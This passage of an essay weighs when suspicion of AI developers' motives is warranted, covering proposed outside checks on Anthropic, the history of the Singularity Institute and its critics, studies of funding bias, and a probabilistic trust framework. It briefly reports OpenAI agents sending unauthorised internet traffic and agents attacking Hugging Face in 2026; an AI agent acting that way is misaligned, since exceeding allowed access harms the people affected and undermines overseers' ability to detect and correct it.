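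Rosenbacke and colleagues disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted their proposals. They support the proposals by comparing them to fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to ship quarantine, but admit that the comparisons are "principles, not proof". Their standard is still useful because anyone can apply it to what a company has published. Anthropic is a good test case because it has published more about its governance than most companies.

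Anthropic can name people inside the company who might say no to its leaders. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sit on the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan its responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework. But Kaplan is one of the seven founders, so he is hardly a check on them. Anthropic's account of the Trust doesn't include a count of decisions that changed after an objection. The company paused some training in 2026, which shows that its leaders can choose to stop work, but nobody has shown that anyone else can stop it against their wishes.

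Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was admitting six METR employees, but they can't stop anything. Amodei has cited bank supervision as a model for such evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill for its pay, and can move from questions to warnings to orders and ultimately freeze a product. They propose paying AI supervisors from a pooled fund and letting them halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above a given size. Anthropic could agree to this by contract without waiting for a law, but it could also withdraw from the contract if a stop became expensive.

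A law could give outsiders some power without letting them halt training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Fear of losing that protection might make a developer listen to the certifiers, but a developer that valued speed more could go without it.

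To deal with AI building AI too fast to check, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for two published times for each new generation of models, the time it took to build and the time an independent team needed to finish a review it had defined in advance. They also want a rule, published beforehand, for what the reviewers must complete before the company takes its next big step.

Building time and checking time both matter. Suppose a company builds a new model every 13 weeks and one team needs 11 weeks to check each one. If AI doubles the speed of building but not of checking, a new model arrives every six and a half weeks. After a year the company has eight models, which need 88 weeks of checking, so the team is 36 weeks behind. The company could hire more reviewers, but qualified ones are scarce. Checking can be slow even for insiders. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet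 traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

Anthropic has published an estimate of how much AI speeds up its development, but the estimate covers only the work of building models. METR spent 11 weeks at the company, which gives a rough idea of how long an outside review takes, although METR was studying the pace of development, not clearing a model for release. Anthropic has also promised a risk report every three to six months, but this schedule is not a condition for starting the next model, so the company falls well short of the standard on this question.

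Anthropic could easily close some of these gaps. It could name who may halt a training run and publish how many decisions changed after someone objected, without revealing anything about its models or slowing down. This would be only weak evidence of good motives, since a self-interested company could do it too, but refusing would be harder to excuse. Giving an outsider the power to stop a profitable model would be much stronger evidence, because the founders would be giving up control they have just taken care to keep.

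## An early case: the Singularity Institute

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI can cite the companies' financial interests. The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, had no product to sell and a budget of about $541,000 in 2009. People distrusted its motives anyway, so its history shows what such distrust looks like when nobody stands to get rich.

The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected someone to build an AI far more intelligent than any human. It thought such an AI would reshape the world to suit its own goals, and that nearly all possible goals would be fatal to people. It therefore wanted to develop a "Friendly AI", whose goals would fit with what people want, and for years it planned to build it itself. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* quotes Yudkowsky's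 reasoning from a talk posted online in 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

### Motives that remain without profit

Power is the most worrying of them. According to the institute's own theory, whoever built the first such AI would settle the future of the world, a bigger prize than any company's shares. The plan was an extreme case of what Ngo calls structural power-seeking, so the worry applies even if nobody at the institute wanted power for its own sake.

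Status was easier to get. Yudkowsky had devoted readers who believed that he understood the greatest danger in history, and he would have lost some of that standing if the danger had turned out to be small. The institute also depended on donations, and frightened people may give more. In 2010 one supporter, who described himself as only upper middle class, said he had provided more than 3 per cent of its running costs that year. Finally, people who have spent years on a theory want it to be needed. Someone who had worked on Friendly AI for a decade would find it hard to accept that the problem might resolve on its own.

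Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director in 2012, wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that its researchers had to accept non-profit salaries and give up the career progress a university would offer. That is good evidence against greed but poor evidence against the other motives, since plenty of people have given up money for influence, admiration or a cause.

### Hibbard's objection that the plan left out politics

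In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called it a fundamental error to ignore the political process. He quoted a document in which the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". The institute also considered regulation unnecessary, because it thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well.

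Hibbard replied that history shows "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He correctly predicted that wealthy organisations would own the computers running the most powerful AIs. He expected those computers to cost five billion dollars, and their owners to give the AIs goals that served profit or military power. He wanted a public movement to push for regulation and a government agency to monitor AI development.

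Two years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the institute still had no answer on politics. The institute's theory implied that the world would be safe only if the institute built advanced AI before anyone else, including Google, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Hibbard found it hard to imagine the institute getting there first, and thought the government would take over the project if the institute got close.

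These objections are about unchecked discretion, and they apply even if everyone at the institute had good motives, since nobody outside could have stopped it if it had been wrong. But Hibbard also accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process", and compared it with Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. His evidence for this accusation, which is about motive, is thinner. He linked to a few mailing-list messages, and a person can doubt, without despising voters, that Congress would write good rules for AI.

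### Yudkowsky's position on good intentions

Yudkowsky did not ask people to rely on his good intentions. As Hibbard reads him, he thought well-meaning and evil designers were equally likely to produce a dangerous AI, because both would probably fail to give it the goals they intended, so good intentions would do little good without competence.

He also thought that designers should not impose their own wishes. In his proposal, the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that. He did not think the AI should simply obey his own present judgement either. A commenter on *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, a 2012 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, paraphrases him as not trusting "the self of this passing moment".

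This is some evidence against the crudest suspicion, since a would-be dictator has little reason to design a machine that overrides his own preferences. But Yudkowsky gave up almost nothing by proposing it when nobody could build the machine. The designers would also have kept a great deal of power, because they would have decided how to work out humanity's wishes and when the system was ready to switch on. Another commenter on Dai's post argued that the people who make an AI should not be the ones who judge its safety, just as patients should not buy a treatment that only the doctor selling it has tested.

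### Kruel and Goertzel ask for the argument

In 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He could follow much of the institute's reasoning but couldn't tell whether it rested on anything solid, and called it a "castle in the air". No third party seemed to have examined it, yet people were donating considerable sums. He wondered why well-known thinkers such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky weren't alarmed.

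Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Kruel hadn't read enough to judge the case, and told him to read Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. He said Kruel should turn his doubts into a probability, because suspending judgement was "not a realistic policy". He also said scientists had no reason to peer-review very long arguments, because they would gain no prestige by working through them.

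He was probably right about the scientists, but explaining why nobody has checked a claim doesn't support the claim. Anyone could in principle have judged the institute's arguments without considering its motives, but that took months of reading, and most outsiders would have given up and taken somebody's word. Kruel's point about famous people was weaker, because few of them had studied the question, and Hinton and Bengio, who are at least as eminent in AI, later became very worried.

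Ben Goertzel asked for something more specific in an October 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which is on the website of IEET, a futurist think tank. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for this, so he tried to construct one from four premises:

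- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people can't stop it.
- If that happens to an AI without a provably friendly design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

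Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible and the others much less so, and he doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. He preferred to build simple AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved.

He had a stake in the matter, because he was building advanced AI himself, and people influenced by the institute had been telling him that his project would kill everyone. He had also held the title of director of research at the institute, which had helped to fund his project. None of this affects his request, because anybody could have refuted him by posting a link to a clear argument, if one existed.

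The institute deserves credit for how it treated Goertzel. He said it had always let people who strongly disagreed with it speak at its conferences, and he was still one of its advisers. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, debated their differences in public, starting with what they agreed on. An organisation that cared only about its status would have had less reason to give its critics an audience.

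### Karnofsky's review

The most thorough criticism came in May 2012 from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he declined to recommend the institute and suggested that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating.

He had three main objections to its arguments. He thought an AI built to a "Friendly" design would still be more than 90 per cent likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He complained that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car, and he expected advanced AI to be safer as a tool of this kind. He also thought it more than 90 per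 cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or make no sense.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, rarely tested itself against measurable goals, and spent most of its time on things other than AI research. Its people seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having achieved much to show it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22 per cent of that year's budget.

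But he praised what he saw as the staff's "sincere wish to do whatever they can to help the world". His review shows that an outsider can think well of people's motives and still advise everyone not to fund them.

Sorting the objections by what they concern, with motive kept apart from competence, gives this result:

| Critic | Objection | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | The plan left out politics and regulation | Who could stop the institute |
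| Hibbard | The institute had contempt for democracy | Motive |
| Kruel | No outsider had checked its claims | Evidence |
| Goertzel | Nobody had written out the argument | Evidence, and competence at explaining |
| Karnofsky | Its theory was dangerous or irrelevant | Soundness of belief |
| Karnofsky | It had weak controls and little to show for its work | Competence |
| Karnofsky | Its people overrated their own rationality | Competence, possibly with status as a motive |

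Only Hibbard's charge of contempt directly accuses the institute of bad motives, so proof that everyone there was sincere would barely have weakened the other objections.

Dai applied the same suspicion to the critics, including himself. He pointed out that they couldn't agree on what to do instead, and admitted that he tended to be most hopeful about the technologies he knew least about. A commenter replied that critics can be right about a bad plan without agreeing on a better one. Suppose there are 10,000 possible research topics, and three critics each make a shortlist of ten that includes the right one. Their lists cover at most 28 topics, so all three would reject almost every wrong topic, but they may still rank different topics first.

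### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser's full reply appeared in July 2012. He conceded little on the theory. He argued that tools have hidden dangers too, and that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent because agents are more powerful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 suggest he was right about the incentive to build agents.

He was much more willing to admit organisational faults. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. Two former employees had committed the theft, and the institute had won court judgments ordering them to repay all of it, though it had recovered only several thousand dollars. It now had fewer bank accounts, which at least three staff members and an outside treasurer checked regularly.

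Karnofsky had shown Muehlhauser a draft of the review before posting it. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky called this reply "a significant mark in SI's favor" because it made him think the institute was more likely to deal with the problems.

That is a sensible inference about competence, since organisations rarely fix faults they deny. Muehlhauser's candour is weaker evidence of good motives. He was new to the job, so he was mostly admitting other people's mistakes, and being candid was an obvious way to impress a charity evaluator. His answer also treated every complaint as being about either how the institute ran itself or something it hadn't explained properly, which left no room for the possibility that the theory itself was wrong.

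He made a riskier admission in his July reply. He wrote that the institute's people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. The institute claimed to be especially good at rationality, so this admission could have weakened its standing with supporters. The new financial controls were even better evidence that it would improve, because it had already made them.

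### Keeping research private

In November 2018 the institute, by then called MIRI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

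In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares explains the safety reason for keeping its research private by default. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of how an AI pursues goals. Some discoveries would help only with safety, but others might help people build more powerful AI, as probability theory eventually helped them build programs that recognise images, and nobody could tell in advance which kind a discovery would be. Soares added that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this, and that MIRI would work faster without pressure to justify its intuitions to a wide audience.

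He acknowledged that he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists and find it harder to recruit, and donors would find it harder to know whether its work was worth supporting.

A self-interested group with no results worth showing would also have wanted to keep its research private. But the policy meant that MIRI gave up the recognition that comes from publishing and found it harder to raise money, though Soares noted that funding was less of a problem than it used to be. The policy is therefore ambiguous evidence about MIRI's motives, but it clearly made scrutiny harder. Eight years after Kruel complained that no third party had examined the institute's reasoning, outsiders could no longer read most of its new research. MIRI could have reduced this problem by letting a few independent scientists read the private work and publish their assessment of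 its quality.

### How the early suspicions turned out

The best evidence about MIRI's motives came two years later, in its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Soares reported that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI also postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans.

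An organisation that cared mainly about donations or its own theory would have had good reason to keep quiet about the failure, and the secrecy would have made that easy. Outsiders couldn't have discovered it by reading the research, though they might have noticed people leaving. Skipping the fundraiser was a smaller sacrifice, because MIRI had already received nearly $6.4 million that year. MIRI also remained somewhat attached to its own outlook. Soares still had some hope in the underlying theory, and MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives other researchers had proposed.

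More than two-thirds of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had co-founded after advising donors not to fund the institute. That may mean the institute had dealt with his complaints, or that he and his colleagues had become more worried about AI.

Hibbard's objection about politics has held up well. He said that safe AI would need policy work and public outreach, and two decades later, readers of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed MIRI's turn towards both. One reader reasoned that if researchers can't speed up safety work, someone has to slow down other AI work.

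The suspicion about power is harder to settle. Commenters in the *Relitigating* thread, some of whom had known MIRI's researchers for years, still disagreed in late 2025 about whether it had ever seriously meant to take over the world with its own AI. They might not have had to guess if MIRI had published more. One commenter recalled that around 2016 it moved from designing an AI that would run everything to designing a limited one that could stabilise the world. Another remembered discussions about using AI to melt every advanced computer chip, to stop anyone building a dangerous rival. A third doubted that building such an AI had been the main plan, but allowed that it might have been during the years of private research.

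The institute may also have made things worse, despite its sincerity. According to an account repeated in the thread, Shane Legg first heard of human-level AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. A commenter broadly sympathetic to the institute thought there was at least a reasonable case that its publicity had brought dangerous AI closer.

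Long before the research failed, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with the institute, predicted that a small team of this kind could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. One commenter thinks the institute proved him right. But the institute gave up an approach that wasn't working, which is much easier than giving up one that is about to succeed. It never came close to having the power its critics feared it would misuse, so nobody knows how it would have used that power.

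## When a worry about motives is warranted

The Singularity Institute had little money to gain, but most people who want to steer AI in 2026 have an obvious financial interest, and so do many of their opponents. An interest alone is not enough to justify a worry about motives, because we would then have to worry about nearly everyone, and the worry would not help us decide whom to trust. It is better to ask first how an interest affects people, and then what else must be true before a worry about a particular organisation is warranted.

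### How interest biases sincere people

The best measurements come from medicine, where different people often test the same product. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials comparing it with a rival's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examined trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when others tested it against the same alternatives.

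These were double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. Oostrom attributes most of the gap to publication, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. This didn't require anyone to fake results, and an employee who decides that a disappointing trial isn't worth writing up may feel she is only being practical.

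Comparing trials of the same drugs matters because companies also tend to test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones. This may explain part of the gap in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, where results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rates the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, so a reader could examine each study, find nothing wrong and still form too favourable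 a view of the products. The same could happen to someone who reads only the safety research that AI companies choose to publish.

Funders can also bias the evidence by choosing which researchers to support. Suppose ten honest scientists disagree about whether a product is harmful, and the manufacturer gives grants to the three who think it is safe. Those three publish more, get promoted and train students, although none of them has changed a finding to please the company. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection" and expect it to affect research on AI. A foundation that fears human extinction could bias the evidence the other way by funding researchers who share its fear.

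In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media from leading journals. They found that 49 per cent of the papers had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20 per cent of them. Industry ties were common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies that blame users, but doesn't prove it, since researchers with ties may already have been more interested in users. The definition of a tie was broad, and included having written a paper with a company's employee.

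People's interests affect what they privately believe as well as what they publish. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who read that a potential investor had hired them.

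In a second experiment, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of its value and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million, so both groups apparently believed their own side's story even when they were paid to be accurate. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

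In an experiment with 56 advisers, those on a flat fee were about as biased as those whose pay depended on the price. An experiment that small could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, but it suggests that working for one side is enough to bias people. An AI executive who gave away all his shares might still overrate the case for his company staying in the AI race.

### Five conditions

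These findings justify a little doubt about everybody with a side. A worry about a particular organisation becomes more warranted as more of these conditions hold:

- It asks for unchecked discretion, the power to make important decisions that nobody else can inspect, stop or reverse.
- Its conduct departs from its stated goal in the direction of its own interest.
- Informed insiders question its honesty.
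- It resists checks that would cost it little.
- The harm it could do is large or irreversible.

A worry about motives, if true, matters more when the person or organisation has more discretion and could do more harm. Departures from the goal, insiders' doubts and resistance to checks are evidence that the worry is true.

An organisation's motives matter much more when it wants to decide alone which models are safe enough for everyone than when it only makes arguments, which outsiders can check. Defenders of such power may cite the need to act quickly in emergencies, which is a reason to let a company act before asking permission, but not to stop others from examining the decision the next day and reversing it.

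The direction of a company's lapses matters because a merely careless company should err both ways, sometimes testing a model for less time than it promised and sometimes for longer. If each lapse were equally likely to help or hurt the company commercially, the chance that at least eight out of ten would help it would be about 5 per cent. Such a record needs an explanation, but it may not be greed. An understaffed safety team is more likely to miss its deadlines than to beat them, and critics seldom note when a company does more than it promised.

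Insiders' doubts about honesty deserve more weight than their other complaints because they affect how far people can trust everything else a company says. Several witnesses testified that Altman had misled colleagues or directors, which he denied. If they are right, outsiders also have less reason to believe his account of a safety test. Someone in most large organisations accuses the leader of lying, so this condition requires accusers who were in a position to know.

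Refusing a check reveals most about a company when agreeing would take little effort and carry little risk. A company has an excellent reason not to let outsiders copy its model weights. It is harder to think of a good reason for Anthropic to have kept the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust private for at least three years. A company could fairly object that a hundred small requests add up to a large burden, but it could still agree to the few most useful ones.

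The same doubt about someone's character can be trivial or urgent depending on what harm they could do. If a restaurant owner lies about hygiene, some customers fall ill, inspectors close the restaurant and other owners learn from it. After an irreversible disaster, there may be no chance to correct anything. Extra caution about an organisation because its technology is dangerous needn't be an insult, even to an honest organisation, just as airlines test pilots for alcohol without believing that most of them drink before a flight.

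### Questions, refusals and accusations

How much evidence an outsider needs depends on what they intend to do with it. A financial interest or an unexplained change of policy is enough to justify asking an organisation to explain itself, because asking does little harm if the explanation turns out to be innocent.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that an article on AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies that new rules might affect. Readers are entitled to ask whether those ties influenced the recommendations. But *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also calls the ties "conveniently hidden", which hints at deliberate concealment. Failing to disclose a tie is weak evidence of that. In the social media study, fewer than half of the papers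 with industry ties disclosed them, and it's unlikely that most of those researchers were trying to deceive anyone.

People can also refuse to give an organisation discretion without finding any fault in it. A bank doesn't let one employee both approve and send large payments, however honest she seems. An organisation that wants power over other people has to make the case for it, even when its leaders may well be honest.

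An accusation of bad faith needs much more evidence. The accuser is claiming that people knowingly misled others, which can ruin an innocent person's reputation and usually ends any chance of cooperation. The accuser has to rule out carelessness, an honest change of mind and self-deception, and the valuation experiment suggests that self-deception is easy. This usually takes a document or testimony that shows what people knew when they spoke. The entry in Brockman's journal about a possible "lie" is this kind of evidence, but one ambiguous entry isn't enough.

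### Combining the evidence

Economists often treat trust as a probability that someone assigns to another person's future conduct, as Furlong explains in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*. This makes it possible to combine several pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

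new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the worry is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the worry is false. A ratio above 1 strengthens the worry, a ratio below 1 weakens it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, an outsider initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a company's leaders would drop their stated goal when keeping to it requires sacrifice. The odds are therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies of either kind behave in these ways.

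The company then breaks a promise. If 60 per cent of companies that would drop their goal break a promise like this, and 20 per cent of other companies do, the ratio is 3 and the odds triple to 0.75. Several employees leave and criticise the leaders, which the outsider considers twice as likely if the worry is true, so the odds double to 1.5. Then the company pauses a profitable project at considerable cost. The outsider thinks this is half as likely if the worry is true, so the odds halve to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability that the worry is true, which is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43 per cent.

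Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the employees left because of the broken promise and knew nothing else against the leaders. Their departures then add no further evidence, so their ratio should be 1 instead of 2. The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 0.5, or 0.375, which is a probability of about 27 per cent. If the employees confirmed the broken promise and also revealed a little more, the ratio might be 1.4, which gives 34 per cent. An outsider can estimate the right ratio by asking how surprising the departures would be to someone who already knew about the promise.

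The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Someone who began at 10 per cent and accepted the original three ratios would end at 25 per cent, and someone who began at 40 per cent would end at 67 per cent. They could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about its leaders. They can't get a starting estimate from the research on industry funding, because it measures how far funders' interests tilt results, not how many organisations abandon their goals.

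### Deciding whether to grant discretion

People need more than a probability, whether 43 or 27 per cent, to decide what to do. The sociologist James Coleman compared placing trust to placing a bet, in which people consider what they could win, what they could lose and how likely they are to win. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract. He stood to lose £200,000 and to gain some future business.

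According to Coleman's *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a rational person trusts another party if the chance that it is trustworthy, divided by the chance that it isn't, exceeds the possible loss divided by the possible gain.

The same rule can be written as a limit on the worry. Let *q* be the probability that a company's leaders would drop their stated goal, *G* the gain from trusting them if they wouldn't, and *L* the loss from trusting them if they would, both compared with refusing. Granting discretion is worthwhile on average if

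(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > 0

which rearranges to

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros (an invented figure), the manager should have agreed only if he thought the chance of losing the money was less than 10,000 ÷ 210,000, or about 5 per cent.

Suppose that giving the invented AI company unchecked discretion would do nine times as much harm if its leaders dropped their goal as good if they kept to it. The limit is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent. Both estimates are far above that, and so was the outsider's estimate of 20 per cent before learning anything about the company. If outside checks reduced the possible harm until it equalled the possible good, the limit would be 50 per cent and both estimates would be below it.

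| Arrangement | Loss compared with gain | Limit on *q* | At 43% | At 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked discretion | *L* = 9*G* | 10% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Discretion with effective checks | *L* = *G* | 50% | Grant | Grant |

The outsider could have spent months finding out whether the departing employees knew anything new, and the answer would not have changed the decision in either row. Without checks, the company would need to make about three more sacrifices as informative as its pause to get from 43 per cent to below 10 per cent. Adding checks can therefore matter more than estimating anyone's motives more precisely.

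Checks can also delay good decisions. If they reduced the gain by a fifth as well as cutting the loss, the limit would fall from 50 to 44 per cent, and the higher estimate would only just pass. A check that exists only on paper, or whose inspector depends on the company, may not reduce the loss.

Medicine offers some evidence that checks can work without anyone judging motives. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, which made it harder to hide disappointing ones. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was significantly smaller afterwards, though attitudes to openness were also changing at the time, so registration may not be the only cause.

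Coleman advises people to look for information about whichever of the three quantities is most uncertain. Arguments about AI leaders mostly concern their characters, but the gain may be the weakest part of the case for trusting them. A company that says a reckless rival will win unless it is given discretion is claiming that the gain, *G*, is enormous. If that is true, the limit rises and even a rather doubtful company may deserve discretion. But the claim usually comes from the company that wants the discretion, so outsiders need other evidence for it.

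A third party can also take on part of the risk. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only their credibility if they recommend the wrong person, from guarantors, who lose their own resources. Hambros was a guarantor, because it owed the Amsterdam bank the £200,000 whether or not the shipowner paid. METR is closer to an adviser. An insurer that had to pay for the damage a model caused would be a guarantor and would have a strong reason to inspect the company properly, although no insurer could compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

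The rule assumes that people care only about average results. Many would want a stricter limit when the loss is permanent. Even without this, the rule is very strict for the worst outcomes. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the limit is 0.1 per cent. Nobody can be that sure of a stranger's motives, so no organisation, even a sincere one, should have unchecked discretion when the stakes are that high.

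### Errors of suspicion and charity

Some people stay suspicious whatever the evidence. If a company keeps training, they call it greedy, and if it pauses, they call that a publicity stunt. In *The Cynic's Conundrum*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that even when people consciously have high motives, a cynic can claim that low ones explain their behaviour better. The claim is sometimes true, but using it against every possible action breaks the rules of probability. If a pause is more likely from a company that would drop its goal, then carrying on must be more likely from one that wouldn't, so an outsider can count either action against the company, but not both.

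This error seems to come naturally. Critcher and Dunning (2011), in *No good deed goes unquestioned*, report four studies in which people looked for selfish motives behind apparently selfless acts, but not for selfless motives behind selfish ones. Participants saw more self-interest in good deeds than their own prior beliefs justified. A critic of OpenAI can guard against this by writing down, before the company's next difficult decision, what it could do to make him less suspicious.

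A charitable view of motives can be just as immune to evidence. An admirer of Anthropic may decide that each promise it dropped was out of date, each critic was bitter and each redaction was necessary. Any of these excuses may be right. But if there are five, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33 per cent. Admirers should therefore count the excuses they accept.

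Both sides sometimes count the same story more than once. Ten articles calling Altman dishonest may all go back to what Sutskever and Murati told the board, and ten praising a company's brave pause may all repeat its own announcement. It helps to trace each report to whoever witnessed the event and count the witnesses instead of the articles.

People also tend to judge their rivals more strictly than their own side. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, surveyed American Republicans and Democrats about why their parties were in conflict. Those who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively but rated their own party no differently. A research digest in The Psychologist reports that negotiators treat the least trustworthy person in the other group as the best guide to the whole group. Someone frightened by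 AI may therefore judge every developer by the worst one, and an investor frightened by regulation may judge everyone who worries about safety in the same way.

The five conditions apply to critics too. An investor who lobbies against safety tests wants the companies he has invested in to keep the discretion they already have, even if he isn't asking to control AI himself. His financial interest is a reason to ask him questions. Whether to worry further depends on his conduct, such as whether he opposed similar tests when they would have burdened only his competitors, and on whether he will disclose his investments, which he could easily do.

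Knowing about these biases does little to reduce them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) describes experiments in which students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident and predicted what a judge would award. Both sides had read the same file, yet the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice the defendants'. Telling the students about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but thought they themselves were immune.

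Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues had half of a new group of 98 business students do this before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 for these students and $21,783 for the others. Only 4 per cent of the pairs who had listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. This was a classroom exercise, and people with careers and friendships at stake may be harder to sway. But anyone about to accuse an AI company of bad faith, or to defend it against the charge, can take ten minutes to write down the best evidence for the other side.
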